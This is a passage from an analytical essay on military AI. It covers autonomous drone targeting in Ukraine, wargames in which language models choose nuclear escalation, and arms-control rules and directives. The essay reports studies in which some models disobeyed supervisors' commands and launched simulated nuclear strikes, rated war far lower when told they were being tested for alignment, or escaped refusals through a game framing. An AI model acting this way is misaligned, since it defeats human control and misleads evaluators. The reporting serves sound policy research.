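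Forces often lose lessons when soldiers leave, but a software update stays in place after the soldier who asked for it has gone. The enemy can still make the lesson obsolete. In 2022 the Avengers team trained its first models on roadside camera footage of Russian columns moving through Ukraine. When the Russians retreated from the north, those models became much less useful, and the team had to adapt to drone footage.

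Developers may also have no video of the part of the flight they most need to see, because terminal guidance takes over when the link to the pilot fails. Unless a second drone observes the strike, nobody may know what the first one hit.

### How much the guidance helps

CSIS estimates that 10 to 20 percent of attacks succeed without autonomous guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. These figures date from March 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025), and The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* still used them in April 2026. Front-line operators told CSIS that manual FPV missions usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, or 30 to 50 percent with highly skilled pilots, so the software seems to help novices much more than experts.

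A large improvement is plausible because jamming makes so many attacks fail. But the estimates come from interviews, some with companies that sell the software, rather than from a trial in which both kinds of drone flew against the same targets. Ukraine ordered only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one for every 200 drones it built, and units may have saved them for particular targets. A "hit" also may not destroy the target, since the drone will probably reach a tank but may miss the weak spot.

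With this many launches, a force can at least measure its progress. If an update raised the hit rate from 70 to 80 percent, about 300 launches of each version would usually be enough to show the difference.

Developers are more cautious about letting software choose the target. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, describes what exists now as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, says in DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) that Ukraine's interceptor drones "currently lack the AI part". Industry figures quoted in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* say that even the existing guidance often needs improvement.

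### Hitting a target and controlling what is hit

The hit rates measure how often drones reach their targets, but not whether those were the right targets or whether a person could still have stopped the attack. If 100 drones lock on to vehicles and 75 hit them, the hit rate is 75 percent even if three of the vehicles hit were civilian cars. A force can therefore learn to hit more often without learning to control its weapons, which requires that people decide what the weapons strike and can still call off an attack.

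Failures of control are harder to notice. A pilot who sees his drone miss a tank knows something went wrong, but if it hits a civilian car he mistook for a military vehicle, he may record a success. Better recognition software does not fully solve this. ZIR's software can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, but the shape of a car does not show who is inside.

Such errors should also be much rarer than misses, so measuring them takes far more launches. To be 95 percent confident that a drone attacks a forbidden target less than once in 10,000 launches, a force would need about 30,000 launches without such an error. Ukraine launches enough drones for that, but somebody would have to check what each one hit.

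CSIS found that people still made the decisions to attack, and *Украински AI*, a Bulgarian summary of a 2026 New Scientist story, says that Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage. But the operator may contribute very little to the decision. In Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив»*, Martyshchenko quotes someone praising software that marks a target a kilometre away, which the operator might not even see. An operator who approves a target he cannot see is relying on the machine's label, as the Patriot crews did.

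Shorter training could make this worse. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, which greatly helps an army short of people, but learning to tell whose vehicle they are targeting may take much longer. Shorter training had already left Patriot crews poorly prepared to question their computer.

Some drones may already choose their own targets. Experts cited by Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, say that Ukraine's Hornet can find and track targets after being launched towards a general area. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former pilot who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says in Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* that the Hornet uses target lock, which lets a drone keep pursuing its target after the operator loses control. His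 description implies much more human control than theirs, though the two may refer to different missions or versions.

The New Scientist story also reports a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a drone manufacturer, says that ten quadcopters were sent to destroy whatever they encountered and that they killed two Russian soldiers. He builds such systems and wants looser rules, so his account needs independent confirmation. If it is true, the test showed that the drones could find and kill people, but it could not show whether they would have spared anyone.

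### Friendly troops and civilians

Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, said that Ukrainian jammers frequently disrupted Ukrainian drones, a less deadly kind of friendly interference. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could go wrong and endanger friendly troops or civilians. The warning is reasonable, but it does not describe a recorded case, and neither man gives a rate of fratricide.

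One case of civilian harm is a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a drone exploded beside a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the New York Times's evidence that nobody was steering it. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian experts who read the code said it showed which objects the drones had learned to attack. They believe that an operator sent the drone towards the station and that it then picked its own final target, probably propane tanks.

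Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna could also be following a fixed route, so the missing antenna proves little by itself. The code is better evidence, but the people who interpreted it were on one side of the war. American reporters saw two similar unexploded drones, not the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Bondar said that if the findings held up, this would be the first documented case of civilians dying in a Russian attack with such a system.

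If the Ukrainian account is right, the software may have recognised what its developers trained it to recognise. The drone missed the propane tanks and hit the wall of a building. A developer who wanted a higher hit rate would train the software to fly around walls, and the next drone might then blow up the propane. A person decided to attack a petrol station, and better image recognition would not have corrected that decision.

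Local people are also adapting. According to *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, they cover gas tanks with slanting plastic sheets to disguise their shape from the drones' cameras. Russian developers could respond by adding pictures of covered tanks to the training data.

Investigators could learn this much partly because the drone's computer was not encrypted. Ukraine encrypts its own software so that Russia cannot copy it, but this would also make it harder for outsiders to investigate a Ukrainian drone that hit the wrong target.

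### Would these habits suit a nuclear crisis?

Launching many drones, accepting the misses and correcting the software makes sense in a long war where a single failure matters little, but it is poorly suited to a crisis between nuclear powers. Suppose one launch in a thousand (an invented figure) hits something the other side regards as part of its nuclear forces. An error that rare would be hard to find among the ordinary misses in Ukraine, yet a force that launched 500 drones in a crisis would have a 39 percent chance of making it at least once, if the errors were independent. A correction might also come too late. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, so an update that took a week would have arrived after the ceasefire.

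Crisis leaders also need to be able to call off an attack, but these drones are valuable because they continue when nobody can reach them. This matters more the farther a drone flies without contact. At 100 km/h, a drone covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds, which leaves little time for new orders anyway. A drone that flies 160 kilometres by itself at the same speed is out of contact for more than an hour and a half. Maultsby was lost over the Soviet Far East for about as long, but he was trying to get home, not carry out an attack.

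Ukraine has already used AI-guided drones against a nuclear power's strategic aircraft. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, it smuggled drones in trucks near Russian airbases and said they hit 41 aircraft. The targets included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine said drones that lost their signal used AI to continue on their planned routes, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it might react differently if such an attack came from another nuclear power.

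Engineers in Ukraine have still been able to correct their software repeatedly under real attack, which Parnas thought could never happen with missile defence. The same methods could also improve control of the weapons if developers measured it. For example, the Avengers team could include ambulances, buses and Ukrainian vehicles in its separate test pictures and fail any model that marked them as targets. Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel, notes that a human drone pilot can hesitate or change his mind at the last moment. If pilots recorded why they called off attacks, developers would have real examples of what a drone should leave alone.

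## Simulated crises: wargames with people and with language models

Ukrainian drone units can practise on real targets every day, but no government can start a nuclear crisis to test its leaders. Governments usually use wargames instead, in which players act as leaders or commanders and make decisions in an invented crisis. Researchers have recently run such games with language models too, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One practical reason is that American national security agencies have begun to use these models, and developers are building tools on them to help senior officials plan, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025).

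### How a crisis wargame runs

The organisers of a wargame write a scenario, divide the players into teams, and brief each team on its country, forces and aims. In each turn, the teams discuss what to do and write down their orders. Umpires then decide what happens, using fixed rules or their own judgement, and tell each team only what its side would know. Afterwards the teams discuss the game, and one may learn that another mistook its warning for the start of an attack.

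In a wargame the players' decisions change the story, whereas an exercise such as Able Archer 83 follows a prepared scenario. A single game can therefore reveal a path to war that its designers had not thought of, and the players can explain why they took each step. It cannot show how likely that path is, because other players or another umpire might have made different choices. (*Thumb on the scale* (2026) draws on the craft of umpiring for ways to improve evaluations in which an AI model does the judging.) Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, points out that there is little evidence about nuclear escalation of any kind, and he wants simulations to challenge conventional wisdom rather than predict crises.

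To learn what causes escalation, researchers have to run the same game many times while changing only one thing, which takes a lot of people. Suppose 60 percent of teams retaliate under one condition and 30 percent under another. A researcher needs about 42 teams in each condition, or some 420 people in teams of five, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even this large difference. Language models are attractive partly because they can play thousands of games for little money.

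### Human games with drones and autonomous forces

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran comparative games of this kind for *Wargame of Drones* (2022). National security professionals faced a crisis in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft, which was a drone in some games and had a crew in others. Players who lost a drone responded with more restraint, and a survey experiment supported the result.

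Something similar seems to have happened in 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump called off a planned strike, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But if governments send drones where they would not risk a pilot, there will be more aircraft to shoot down, so overall escalation may not fall even if each loss leads to less retaliation.

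*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the research institute RAND, describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. Players chose how much their forces could do without human approval, and changed these settings during the game to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

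These results are compatible, because a person decided how to respond to the loss of a drone in Lin-Greenberg's wargames, while the machines in RAND's could respond by themselves. Lin-Greenberg's evidence is stronger, since he compared two versions of the same crisis. RAND's designers had to assume how future machines would behave, and those assumptions helped produce the result.

All these players knew that nobody would die. Some may have escalated out of curiosity, and others may have held back because colleagues were watching. Comparing two versions of a game removes part of this problem, since the players in both know it is a game, but it does not help if the pretence affects behaviour more in one version. Losing an imaginary pilot probably provokes less anger than losing a real one, so Lin-Greenberg's games may understate the difference between losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft.

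### The first games between language models

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight invented nations in a crisis lasting 14 simulated days. According to Elbaum and Panter, a single model played all eight nations in each game. Every day each nation chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. A language model then described the results, as an umpire would. The researchers tested five models in games that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each simulation ten times. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game.

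The researchers scored each action from −2 for the most peaceful to 60 for a nuclear attack, so one nuclear attack cancelled out 30 peace initiatives. A nation's average therefore depended heavily on rare, extreme actions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones.

Max Lamparth and colleagues also published a study in 2024 in which they gave national security experts and language models a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

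### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer contest between newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of two nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that raised the action by up to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

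At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight concessions on the list. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. Payne attributes GPT-5.2's two cases in the main text to accidents that made already extreme choices worse, but writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, so it is less clear than the main text suggests that these cases were accidents.

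GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline, and its median peak on the 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175 to 900. Payne suspects that safety training had made the model reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance.

The rules offer a simpler explanation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. On the last turn before a deadline, a side that was behind would lose if it held back, and its opponent would have no later turn to retaliate if it attacked. A real leader would still have to deal with the consequences after the deadline. Players also had little to gain from concessions under these rules, so the absence of concessions is weak evidence that the models could never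 recommend them.

But the rules cannot explain everything, because different models played the same scenario differently. In a crisis about an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached the threat of strategic nuclear attack in a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Claude never reached all-out nuclear war in 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself. That record does not rule out a substantial risk, because a player with a 19 percent chance of reaching all-out war each time would still have about a one in twenty chance of never doing so in 14 appearances.

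No one seems to have independently repeated the tournament, although Payne has published the code. But other researchers have put GPT-5.2 in quite different nuclear crises.

### One model, very different answers

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises in which a nuclear power had to decide how far to escalate. Eight models answered each version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose a strike less than 2 percent of the time.

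Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, made a strike much more attractive. Only the model's own country had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game at once. Touchent told the models that their country's leaders expected to win, and left civilians out of the prompt. Touchent ran each condition 30 times with nine models. Even when its country was already winning comfortably, GPT-5.2 launched in every English run.

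| Set-up | What nuclear use could gain | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent's game | Immediate victory without retaliation | 93–100% of runs, depending on the condition |
| Payne's games with a deadline | Territory, and perhaps escape from certain defeat | All appearances |
| Payne's games without a deadline | Territory, but the opponent could respond | 17% of appearances |
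| Jensen and colleagues' questions | No score or winner | Under 2% of answers |

The percentages count different things. A model that chose a nuclear strike in 2 percent of separate decisions would choose at least one strike in about a third of 20-turn games. Even allowing for this, the results vary too widely to call GPT-5.2 generally cautious or aggressive. An official who asked it for advice would need to know how it behaved with their own prompts and documents.

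Small changes in wording mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of Touchent's English runs when its country was already winning, but in none of the Japanese runs. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the launch rate to 93 percent. With an English prompt that told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent. The Japanese answers often mentioned moral costs that were not in the prompt. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

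Touchent suspects that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons with their victims more than English texts do. Payne suggests that models may treat battlefield nuclear weapons as usable because they learned from Cold War strategists who wrote about the weapons that way. Both explanations are plausible, but outsiders cannot check them because developers disclose too little about their training data.

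The country a model plays can also affect how aggressive it is, and this effect can reverse between studies. In an earlier benchmark by Jensen's group, which Elbaum and Panter summarise, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. In the 2026 questions, models chose nuclear threats or strikes about 10 percent of the time for the United States, the lowest average of any country, and 31 percent for North Korea. The 2026 models were newer and the questions covered different decisions, so the studies do not strictly contradict each other. Some of the differences between countries may also reflect real policies. In a sample that the researchers reviewed, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

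The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The researchers changed the order of the options each time, but found that order had little effect in these scenarios. An officer who asked only once could mistake one of several possible answers for the model's settled advice.

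The list of options seems to have mattered less than one might expect, at least in crises. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers, and reviewers could match most of the alternatives the models proposed to options already on the list. In arms control, where the only listed options were to cooperate or refuse, models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and proposed to cooperate if certain conditions were met.

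### Prompts and settings that reduce escalation

Prompts may be able to reduce a model's aggression as well as increase it. Elbaum and Panter tested this by repeating part of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They used only the peaceful start and ran each version ten times.

One change was to the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Another added a short request to the prompt. One version told the model to write privately about balancing its aims against the risk of provoking others, and another told it to write privately about ways to de-escalate. A third version added a 50-word summary of research on escalation.

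| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research | | 8% |
| Private note on balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Private note on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

These are large effects for such simple changes. The study also partly replicates Rivera's result, because the nations still escalated somewhat under every version. It concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. It argues that using a model with little safety training made the test hard, though such a model may also have had more room to improve.

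Lowering the temperature makes a model's likely choices more likely. In a simplified example with two options, a model that picks one option 80 percent of the time at a temperature of 1.0 will pick it 94 percent of the time at 0.5, whether that option is peace or war. The lower temperature probably helped in this game because the model's violent choices were the less likely ones. In Touchent's game, it could make a model that already launches in most runs launch even more often.

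With the de-escalation note, the model also took no nuclear actions, but it had taken few without the note. It had averaged 0.08 per nation in each game, or about six across all ten games. If those six came from only two games, there would be an 11 percent chance of seeing none in ten new games even if the note had no effect. The drop in the average score is stronger evidence that the note worked.

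If a model de-escalates more after being asked to think about de-escalation, that mostly shows that it follows instructions. An official who wants restraint can use this, but a different official could ask for the opposite. Jensen and colleagues found that adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear choices in three of eight models, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

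The escalation score also does not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge. A model that always recommended doing nothing would score well, but a government under attack would probably ignore it. In Payne's games without deadlines, opponents learned that they could safely pressure GPT-5.2. Useful advice would have to limit escalation while still showing opponents that an attack would have consequences.

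### What people can learn from playing

Games between models can show how people would behave only if the models choose as people do. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with groups of American MBA students in four training simulations, on topics including Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second round, after the students had discussed the first, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent.

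Each decision offered three to six options, so picking at random would match the students' choices 17 to 33 percent of the time. By the second round, the models matched them about that often. But the study does not compare student groups with each other, and a second group might not have matched the first much more often than the models did. The study is therefore poor support for using models in place of people, but it does not show that the models' choices were worse.

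There is very little direct evidence on whether people who train in simulated crises do better in real ones. A good test would randomly assign some officials to crisis games and then compare how they and their colleagues handled real crises. There seems to be no such study, and it might take decades to complete one because real crises are so rare.

Research on simpler tasks helps a little. Teams who tried the Navy's prototype displays after Vincennes recognised threats sooner, but the researchers measured this in a simulator. The Vincennes crew had rehearsed this kind of task shortly before the shootdown. A good result in an exercise therefore does not guarantee a good decision in battle, although the crew might have done even worse without the practice.

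Practice can also teach the wrong expectations. If nine out of ten unknown aircraft in an exercise turn out to be attackers, the crew will learn that unknown aircraft are usually attackers. Before 2003, Patriot crews had practised against threats but not false alarms. A better exercise would include many harmless contacts and a few broken instruments, and its umpires would credit crews for holding fire.

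If fear teaches people caution, as Cohen argues, a frightening wargame might teach it too, but nobody knows whether caution learned in a weekend game would last until a crisis years later. The volunteers in the experiments he cites made their choices soon after they were frightened.

Games have a clear advantage over real crises because umpires can replay the same decision with a lost pilot, a late message or a more nervous opponent, and show the player the versions that end in war. A leader in a real crisis sees only the outcome that happened. Replays would address the problem of luck directly, although the umpires would still have to choose how likely each version was.

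A game needs less realism to teach practical lessons than to train judgment under fear. Officials can find out in a game that they do not know whom to call, or that nobody has a list of the missile tests due that week. They can then fix the problem even if they were never frightened. Judgment under fear is much harder to train, and there is little evidence that games have trained it.

### Whether trained models become safer

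A developer could train a model on thousands of crisis games and reward it for avoiding escalation. Elbaum and Panter suggest further training on specialised examples but did not try it. Apparently no one has published a test of whether a model trained on crisis games behaves more safely outside them.

In Rivera's study, GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other models and was the only one not further trained on human ratings of its answers. This suggests that this ordinary safety training reduces escalation, though the models differed in other ways. Later safety training has not solved the problem. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models by Xu and colleagues, summarised by Fujimoto and Benz, some models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning ability did not remove the risk.

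*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives a reason to distrust good results. Chupilkin asked 20 current models to rate, from 0 to 100, their willingness to start a war in 32 scenarios that varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Each model rated each scenario ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it.

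The sentence reduced average willingness from about 21 to 7, and every model's average fell. It also changed the models' apparent reasons. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models when it was included. This was mostly because success and public support had less effect, since the effect of civilian deaths showed no clear overall increase.

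Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. The sentence was unusually direct, and a model may have treated it as a hint about the answer the user wanted. A developer who tested only with such a hint would still overestimate how restrained the model was without it.

Games may cause the opposite error. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly. The game got around their usual caution, so the launch rates may overstate how often the same models would recommend a launch to a real government. Human players also know they are in a game, but a researcher can ask them afterwards how seriously they took it. A model's answer would be less reliable, since models can give explanations that leave out what influenced them.

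A developer who trained a model on crisis games could therefore test it on crises unlike those games, much as Ukraine's Avengers team tests drone software on separate pictures. The test could change the language, add or remove a deadline, allow negotiation, and leave out any hint that it was a test. Advice is harder to check than image recognition, because experts can usually tell whether a picture contains a tank but often disagree about whether a country should back down.

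## Rules and agreements written after crises

Most of the repairs that followed these failures involved only one armed force. NORAD built a test centre and the US Army gave Patriot a new firing control, and either could have reversed the change on its own. A written rule or an agreement with a rival should be harder to reverse, and it also binds people who did not live through the crisis. But governments have written few of them, and those about AI require less than the older ones about ships.

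### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev waited hours for each other's letters to pass through embassies, coders and translators. By the end Khrushchev broadcast his replies on Moscow radio because it was quicker. In June 1963 their negotiators signed a memorandum on a direct link, which opened on 30 August. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former intelligence official writing for NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, lists the link first among the "dizzying array of agreements" that the two shaken governments reached over the next decade.

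The hotline was a teleprinter link, despite the popular image of a red telephone. Each government typed in its own language and the other side translated. Writing was slower than talking, but it left a record and gave leaders time to think before replying. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup.

The best evidence that the hotline helped comes from the Six-Day War of June 1967, when the superpowers backed opposite sides and exchanged about twenty messages over it. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where they were going and why. Without that message, Soviet commanders would have seen American warplanes heading for a war zone with no explanation. Nobody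 knows how they would have reacted, so it is hard to claim that the hotline prevented anything, but it did carry the kind of information that prevents a misreading.

A hotline can pass on only what the sender knows. McNamara could not have used one to explain Maultsby's stray flight before he knew about it. The other side also has to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. India and Pakistan agreed their ceasefire of May 2025 over a military hotline, but they had the same hotline during the preceding four days of fighting.

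### Collisions at sea

The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea resulted from a series of dangerous encounters rather than a single crisis. American and Soviet warships had spent years shadowing each other and cutting across each other's bows. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed in the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the US navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed the agreement in May 1972.

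Under the agreement, captains must keep out of the other navy's formations, and a ship on surveillance must stay far enough away not to endanger or embarrass the ships it is watching. Captains may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots may not simulate attacks either. The Soviet side had wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the negotiators left it out.

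The two navies must also report collisions and other incidents to each other through their naval attachés, and meet regularly to review the agreement. This keeps most complaints between naval officers, who can recognise a dangerous manoeuvre and have less reason than politicians to turn it into a public dispute.

US Navy officials reported fewer dangerous encounters after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, and the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called it a "quiet success" in a 1985 study. Relations were already improving in 1972, so the agreement cannot account for all of the change. But the two navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when relations had soured again, which suggests that they found the meetings useful. The agreement did not stop deliberate acts. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American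 warships off Crimea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

A less familiar agreement, made by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1971, applies more directly to false alarms like those at NORAD. Each government promised to notify the other at once of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, or of unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, if the event could lead to nuclear war. Each government decides for itself which events qualify. Brezhnev cited a press report when he complained about the false alarm of November 1979, so Washington had probably not told him much.

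### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on weapons with autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012. Scharre led the group that drafted it (Scharre, 2023). The directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that it neither requires a "human in the loop" nor uses the phrase.

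The Department of Defense's revised *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to test it again if its software changes, including through machine learning. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for instructions. Operators must have controls they can understand and training in what the system cannot do.

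A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself also needs approval from senior officials, once before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

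Neither version of the directive names an accident, so readers must partly infer which failures it was meant to prevent. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) lists possible causes of failure, including human error, poor interaction between people and machines, lost communications, jamming and decoys. Most of that list fits the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which Scharre later analysed at length. The requirement for understandable controls could have come from the Vincennes inquiry.

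But the directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review. One exemption covers systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack while an operator supervises them, as Patriot and Aegis do. The best-documented failures of automated weapons therefore involved a kind of system that senior officials do not have to review, although the testing and training rules still apply to it. The exemption exists because a crew under missile attack cannot do without automation, but it means that the strictest check applies mainly to weapons that nobody has much experience with.

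Outsiders also cannot tell whether the reviews have ever stopped or changed a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional report saying that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review, and a Pentagon official asked about the reviews in 2023 would not discuss individual systems. Developers may have avoided building anything that needed a review, in which case the rule had some effect. They may also have described their weapons in ways that avoided a review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department was still largely silent on the subject.

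Another gap is that the directive governs weapons, but it is much less clear whether it covers software that only recommends targets. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes closing this gap by classifying systems by what they do instead of what their owners call them. Any system that depends on machine learning and helps to choose or attack targets would get extra oversight, even if it only advises a person who makes the decision. This would cover a machine-learning program that ranks targets for an officer, but not the Harpy, which follows simple, predictable rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

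### An update with a deadline

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. By early December there seemed to be no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text apparently still applied.

Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), wants the military to adopt AI faster. It also says that systems must be reliable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. Yearly reviews are a sensible idea for software that changes this quickly. The order even defines "AI incident response", covering how agencies should detect, analyse and recover from failures, but its published text never uses the term again. (It has a classified annex, which may.)

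Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rushed update could shorten testing or weaken human judgement over the use of force. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, gives grounds for this worry. It covers targeting doctrine that the military revised in April without announcing it. The new doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and Hawley found that people do roughly this job badly. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide any.

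The doctrine also has new material on reducing civilian harm. It appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that had hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab during the war of early 2026, but the Joint Staff attributes the changes to a multiyear process that drew on exercises and wargames. The strike may therefore have had little influence on them.

The Pentagon's plans for using autonomous weapons have firmer dates than its rules for them. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page schedule for a new headquarters that is supposed to start operating by 1 October 2027. The milestones she reports cover legal powers, the choice of a commander and career fields for robotics, but not testing.

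Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also tried to set limits. It wanted its contract to rule out use in fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the dispute went to court. Under Trump's order, no company may be able to disable a military AI system, or to change one materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This should protect crews from unannounced changes that make software hard to trust, but it also prevents a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault from switching the system off.

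### Ten projects under review

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which had examined NORAD's computers in 1981, published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects on 14 October 2026. The projects included software to identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. GAO asked an official from each project how the project followed the department's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI, which call for testing, oversight and monitoring in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main answers.

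| What officials told GAO | Projects out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Requirements were not aligned with the guidelines | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

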